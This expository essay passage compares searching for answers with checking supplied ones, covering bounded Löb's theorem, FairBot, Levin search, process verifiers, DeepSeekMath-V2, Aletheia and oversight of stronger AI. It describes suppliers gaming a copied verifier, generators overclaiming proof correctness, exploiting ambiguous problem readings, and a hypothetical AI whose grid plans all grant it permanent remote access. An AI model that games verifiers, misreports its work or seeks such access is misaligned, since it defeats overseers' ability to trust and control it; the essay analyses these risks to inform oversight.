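Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real computer can only search so far. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved that a version of the theorem still holds for limited searches, so spurious proofs remain a possible concern for real agents.

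Write $\Box_k P$ for "$P$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about a program with search limit $k$. In a simple case of the theorem, if the proof system proves

$$\Box_k\, p(k) \to p(k) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

then it also proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold. The proofs also have to be reasonably efficient to encode, which Critch expects of practical theorem provers.

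Slepnev's example therefore also works when the supplier's search is limited. Let $p(k)$ be the statement $X$ for a supplier that checks every proof of up to $k$ characters. If the supplier finds a proof of $p(k)$, the agent obeys and makes $p(k)$ true, so $p(k)$ has a proof whenever $k$ is above the threshold. The proof's length grows only with the number of digits in $k$, so a large enough search will find it. A very short search would protect the agent but miss most useful proofs.

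The same effect can be beneficial. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch considers players that are programs able to read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

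When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Critch's theorem there is such a proof, and both copies find it. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in this case, and at first none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most thought that each copy would wait for the other until its search ran out, and then defect.

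Each player then gets 2 instead of 1. Opponents can't exploit FairBot, because if they are going to defect, there is no proof that they will cooperate. Two different programs can also cooperate this way if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

Like Slepnev's supplier, FairBot searches for a proof of only one particular statement, and the statement it proves is true because programs act on the proof. The outcome is good because FairBot's designer chose a statement that the players benefit from making true, whereas Slepnev's agent let the supplier choose.

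## When should a system search for itself, and when should it check what others supply?

Checking supplied answers usually takes less computation than searching for them, and it lets a system use answers it could not have found alone. But whoever supplies the answers decides which ones the system gets to check. A system that searches for itself avoids this dependence, but it spends computation on every failed attempt, and a long search can turn up wrong answers that its own verifier accepts.

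| | Checks what others supply | Searches for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One check per candidate | Generating and checking every candidate, including the failures |
| Coverage | Any answer that someone sends and the verifier can check | Any answer the search can reach within its budget |
| What the user has to trust | The verifier and the statement of the task | The same, plus the generator if the verifier makes mistakes |
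| Exposure to manipulation | The sender picks the candidates and can aim at the verifier's mistakes | There is no sender, but the search can hit those mistakes by itself |

A verifier can be small enough for people to inspect, as Lean's kernel is, because it doesn't need the knowledge that went into finding the answer. But it can only accept or reject what it receives. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight to Rome under 200 euros. The traveller can easily check that the suggested flight exists and costs 190 euros. But if the agent earns a commission on that flight, the agent may not mention another for 90 euros. A traveller who searched the timetables would see both, but the search would take an evening. The supplier's choice of what to send matters even more to an agent that acts on proofs about its own options, since a supplier can mislead it with a spurious proof that is valid.

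### What an accepted answer costs

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a judge, that one candidate in ten is right and the verifier accepts 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 14 of every 100 candidates, and 68% of those are right. If generating a candidate takes 10 units of work and checking it takes 1, all 100 take 1,100 units, or about 79 for each accepted answer.

The user could add a second check of the same quality and keep only the candidates that pass both. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes:

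| Checks on each candidate | Cost per accepted answer | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 79 | 68% |
| Two, with independent errors | 130 | 98% |
| Two, where 1% of wrong candidates always fool both | 119 | 90% |
| Two, with exactly the same errors | 86 | 68% |

An independent second check raises the average cost per accepted answer in this table, mainly because it removes wrong answers that had lowered the average. The cost per right answer rises only from 116 to 133 units, while the number of wrong answers accepted for every 100 right ones falls from 47 to between 2 and 3. The second check is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 38 units of harm, which is less than the cost of generating four candidates. Running the second check only on candidates that pass the first reduces the cost per accepted answer from 130 to 120 units.

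If someone else generates the candidates, the user only has to run the checks, which takes about 7 units per accepted answer with one check per candidate. With an honest supplier of the same ability, 68% of those answers are still right. But a dishonest supplier with a copy of the verifier can test wrong answers in private and send only one that passes, which the user then accepts after a single check. At a 5% false-positive rate, finding such an answer takes the supplier an average of 20 attempts and 220 units.

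If a searcher's generator can't reach a right answer, the searcher will also end up accepting a wrong one, after using 220 units on average. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) cites recent evidence that widening a search guided by imperfect scores can make a model's reasoning less accurate.

### Levin's universal search

In principle, anyone with a fast verifier can use Levin search to find solutions nearly optimally. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, dates the method to a 1973 publication by Leonid Levin.

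*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two programs that might both solve a problem, where nobody knows which is faster. A computer can run them side by side, giving each half of its time, and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster program would take alone.

Levin's search does this with every possible program. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that a program $p$ with a length of $l(p)$ bits gets a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computer's time. A 10-bit program, for example, gets 1/1,024 of it. Most programs output nonsense, so the search checks every output and stops at the first one that passes. If some program $p$ solves the problem, the total time is at most

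$$2^{l(p)} \times (\text{running time of } p + \text{time to check its answer}).$$

The factor $2^{l(p)}$ depends on the program's length but not on the problem's size, so it is the same for a 9-by-9 Sudoku grid as for a 900-by-900 one. If P equals NP, Levin's search therefore already solves every solvable Sudoku in polynomial time, although nobody has proved that it does.

The constant factor makes Levin's search impractical. Suppose the best program is five characters long, or 40 bits, and solves the problem in one second. The search could take $2^{40}$ seconds, or about 35,000 years. For a program of 125 characters, the constant factor is about $10^{301}$.

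A better guess about which programs to try can reduce the constant. *The New AI* writes this constant as $1/P(p)$, where $P(p)$ is the share of time that program $p$ gets. Levin's method sets this share by the program's length alone. A language model that writes a working program once in every 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts on average, however long the program is. Much of what a generator learns in training can be thought of as a better way to divide search time among programs.

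Levin's search also shows why a searcher needs a good verifier. It favours short, fast programs, so it tends to find the simplest way to pass the check. With the faulty Sudoku check that ignores the given digits, it would probably find a short program that fills the grid in a regular pattern long before it found one that solves the puzzle.

Hutter designed a different algorithm that doesn't need a quick way to check answers. It searches for proofs that a program computes the correct output within a certain time limit, then runs the fastest program it has found. For large problems, it is at most about five times slower than any program with such a proof, if the time limit is quick to calculate. But it has an enormous fixed delay, which roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof.

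### Checking unfinished answers

A system that searches for an answer can save a great deal of work if its verifier can reject a bad answer before the generator finishes it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the savings from a *process verifier*, which checks whether the beginning of an answer can be continued into an acceptable one.

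In their simplest example, the generator writes a string of $D$ bits, choosing each at random, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. A verifier that checks only finished strings will reject about $2^D$ of them before one passes. Each string takes $D$ calls to the generator, so the average total is

$$D \times 2^D.$$

With a perfect process verifier, the generator can replace each wrong bit immediately. It needs two attempts per bit on average, or $2D$ calls for $D$ bits. For 20 bits, this reduces calls from about 21 million to 40.

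Botta and colleagues also proved that some tasks are hard for any algorithm without a process verifier. In one, the generator's behaviour depends on a secret string of $D - 1$ bits, and the algorithm learns nothing about the string until it tries it exactly. The algorithm needs at least $2^{D-1}$ calls on average in the worst case. Another task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Anyone can check a choice by adding the numbers, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

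These results count calls to the generator but leave out the process verifier's computation, which can be enormous. In the adding task, a perfect process verifier would have to determine whether the numbers chosen so far can still lead to the right total. That is as hard as solving the problem, so the difficulty moves from the generator to the verifier. Such a verifier is like the imaginary program that could quickly tell whether a partly filled Sudoku grid can be completed.

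In practice, developers train a process verifier, and it makes mistakes. If it accepts 1% of wrong bits in the 20-bit example, about 18% of attempts will contain an error that no continuation can repair. Botta and colleagues therefore let the generator *backtrack* by erasing the last few tokens when the verifier rejects the text so far. They tested this on writing matched brackets and on writing test cases for Python functions. Backtracking produced more accurate and varied results than standard methods, with less computation.

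### Training a generator and a verifier together

A system can also use its search to improve its verifier. Shao, Luo and colleagues did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check directly.

The researchers first trained the verifier on sample proofs that experts had scored 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had a fatal error. It learned to list a proof's problems and then predict the experts' score. But a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the problems. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. When they added its assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier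 also measured that quality, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write lists that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no more accurate.

The researchers then used the verifier to train a generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and grade it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed this by rewarding accurate self-grading. For answers in the right format, the reward was

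$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism.

Suppose the generator has written a worthless proof, and the verifier wrongly gives it full marks with probability $q$. With $m$ fixed at 1, a generator that claims the proof is correct gets an average reward of $q$. One that admits the proof is worthless gets $0.76q + 0.24(1-q)$. Admitting it gives the higher reward only if $q$ is below one half, so this reward encourages honesty only when the verifier catches most worthless proofs.

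As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with errors that the verifier often missed, and these proofs became new training material. To label them, the researchers ran many checks on each proof, then ran further checks to confirm any problems they found. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times itself, a total of 4,096 checks in the first round. It then repeatedly revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Because 64 checks by one model could all miss the same error, experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

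### Aletheia and 700 open problems

In Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser tries to fix them. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. All three parts use a Gemini model and work in ordinary language.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that when the model saw the finished solution without the thinking that had led to it, it noticed flaws it had previously missed. They suggest this may be because training encourages a model to bluff while it is solving a problem, or because a long line of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

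In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened. The verifier reduced the 700 problems to 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
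| Right, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Right, and for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of these solutions were therefore wrong even though Aletheia's verifier had accepted them. By contrast, about 96% of the solutions returned by a version with a newer model on a set of olympiad-style problems were right. The difficulty of the open problems probably explains much of the difference, since accepted answers are less reliable when right ones are rare.

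The verifier was still useful, because the team didn't have enough experts to read 700 solutions. But the most time-consuming work came afterwards, when the experts had to work out what Erdős had meant and whether anyone had already published a solution. The team at one point thought that nine of the 13 meaningful solutions were new, but all but four turned out to have precedents in the literature.

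A proof checker could have rejected the 137 wrong solutions if someone had translated them into Lean, but it would have accepted the other 50. Aletheia tended to answer whichever reading of an ambiguous question was easiest. This had much the same effect as deliberately exploiting the ambiguity, though nobody was trying to mislead the verifier. AlphaProof Nexus ran into the same kind of ambiguity.

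To see whether separate checking helped, the team gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model without Aletheia's separate steps. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. This comparison favours Aletheia because the team chose problems that Aletheia had already solved.

The December error rate also soon became outdated. In February 2026 the team ran Aletheia twice on ten research problems, using newer models. Both times it offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six solutions correct in one run and five in the other. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if it is right more often when it answers.

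### Should a model check its own work?

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed *LLM-Modulo*, a design in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs check them. If a plan for stacking blocks moves a block that has another on top of it, the checker reports the error and the model tries again. In the group's earlier experiments on puzzles and planning problems, models' criticism of their own answers often made the results worse. A sound outside checker improved the results, so a model's guesses can be useful even if the model can't judge them.

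More recent systems show that self-checking can work, but outside checking still has an advantage. Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from checking themselves. They measured this with *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's own accuracy. In the cost example, one check gives a gain of 58 percentage points and two independent checks give 88.

Developers can estimate verifier gain from a single round of checking. Lu and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of sampling up to ten answers until the verifier accepted one. Across 144 generator-verifier pairs, the estimates predicted the improvement well. The verifier's accuracy predicted it less well, because stronger models were more accurate verifiers overall but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

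An outside checker helps mainly because it is less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes. A model can get some of the same benefit by rechecking its work afresh, as in Aletheia, or by learning from another verifier's verdicts, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. If the task allows it, running a program's tests or a proof checker is better still, because these don't share the model's errors at all.

### How much computation should go to checking?

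A developer with a fixed budget can use it to generate more solutions or to check each one more thoroughly. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these options on maths and science questions. If a system writes $S$ solutions and checks each one $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost is proportional to

$$S\,(1 + \lambda V).$$

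In the main experiment, a check could be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks used as much compute as 65 solutions without checks. Earlier comparisons often counted only the solutions, which greatly understated the compute that checking required.

The simplest alternative to checking is to have the model generate many solutions and take the most common answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths, a trained verifier needed eight times as much computation to match this majority vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Checking helped more on harder problems. On a more difficult competition, it almost doubled the number of problems solved, but used 256 times as much computation.

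Majority voting stopped improving after about 128 solutions, since more votes can't help if the most common answer is wrong. It also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for proofs or research plans.

Singhi and colleagues found that as the computing budget grows, it is best to increase both the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution, but to increase solutions faster. The best number of solutions grew with the 0.57th power of the budget and the best number of checks per solution with the 0.39th power, so 100 times the budget means about 14 times as many solutions and six times as many checks on each. These figures come from one small model, and a better verifier would change them. Training the verifier was enough to reduce the computation needed for checking by a factor of up to 16.

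Later studies also suggest checking selectively. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that, on maths tests, letting a model reason for longer used computation more efficiently than checking its answers afterwards. Among the methods applied after the model had answered, checking only some of the answers worked best. *BudgetVerify* (2026) used a program to decide how thoroughly to check each answer to a financial question. For all six models tested, accuracy rose substantially at first, then more slowly as the checks used more resources.

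*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) considers systems that give every candidate a score, which takes little effort, before deciding whether to run a full check, which takes much more. It proves that the best policy is to check a candidate only if its chance of passing is high enough to justify the effort. Suppose half the candidates get a high score and pass the full check 40% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. If generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 20, checking them all takes 93 units for each one that passes, while checking only the high-scoring half takes 55. But if generating and scoring a candidate takes 10 units and checking it takes 1, checking them all takes slightly less effort, at 49 units compared with 53.

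### Overseeing a stronger AI

An overseer who is less capable than an AI system usually can't find the answers that the system can, so relying only on their own search would lose most of the system's benefit. Checking is the better choice if the overseer has a sound verifier, writes the formal statement before seeing any answers, and would be satisfied with any answer that passes. Some software tasks come close to meeting these conditions. For example, an engineer can ask an untrusted AI for a sorting program and a proof that it always sorts correctly, and if the proof fails, the engineer has lost only some time.

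If the verifier can make mistakes, oversight gets harder as the AI gets stronger. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, even when they aren't trying to hide them. Limiting how often the AI can submit work can help, but not if it can practise on a copy of the verifier, so the overseer would also have to keep the verifier secret or change it often.

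The overseer has more reason to search when it matters which acceptable answer they get. Suppose a city asks an AI for plans to modernise the software that runs its power grid. The AI offers three plans that pass the safety tests, but all three give the AI permanent remote access. If the city's engineers, or a weaker AI they trust, had produced even a mediocre plan without remote access, the city would know the access wasn't necessary. It would also have a plan to fall back on, like the agent that takes its default action when it receives no valid proof of a better one.

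Overseers should also search for themselves when an AI claims its work has no flaws, because an AI that wants its work accepted has no reason to supply evidence against it. The overseer can look for flaws directly, pay someone else to find them, or wait until the AI has finished and then pick random parts to examine closely.

For some questions, the overseer can neither check an answer reliably nor find a good one alone. A country's long-term strategy for managing advanced AI may be one of them. The overseer can still use an AI's suggestions for small, easily reversed steps whose results will soon be visible, but the fact that an answer passed a weak check isn't a good enough reason to do something irreversible.
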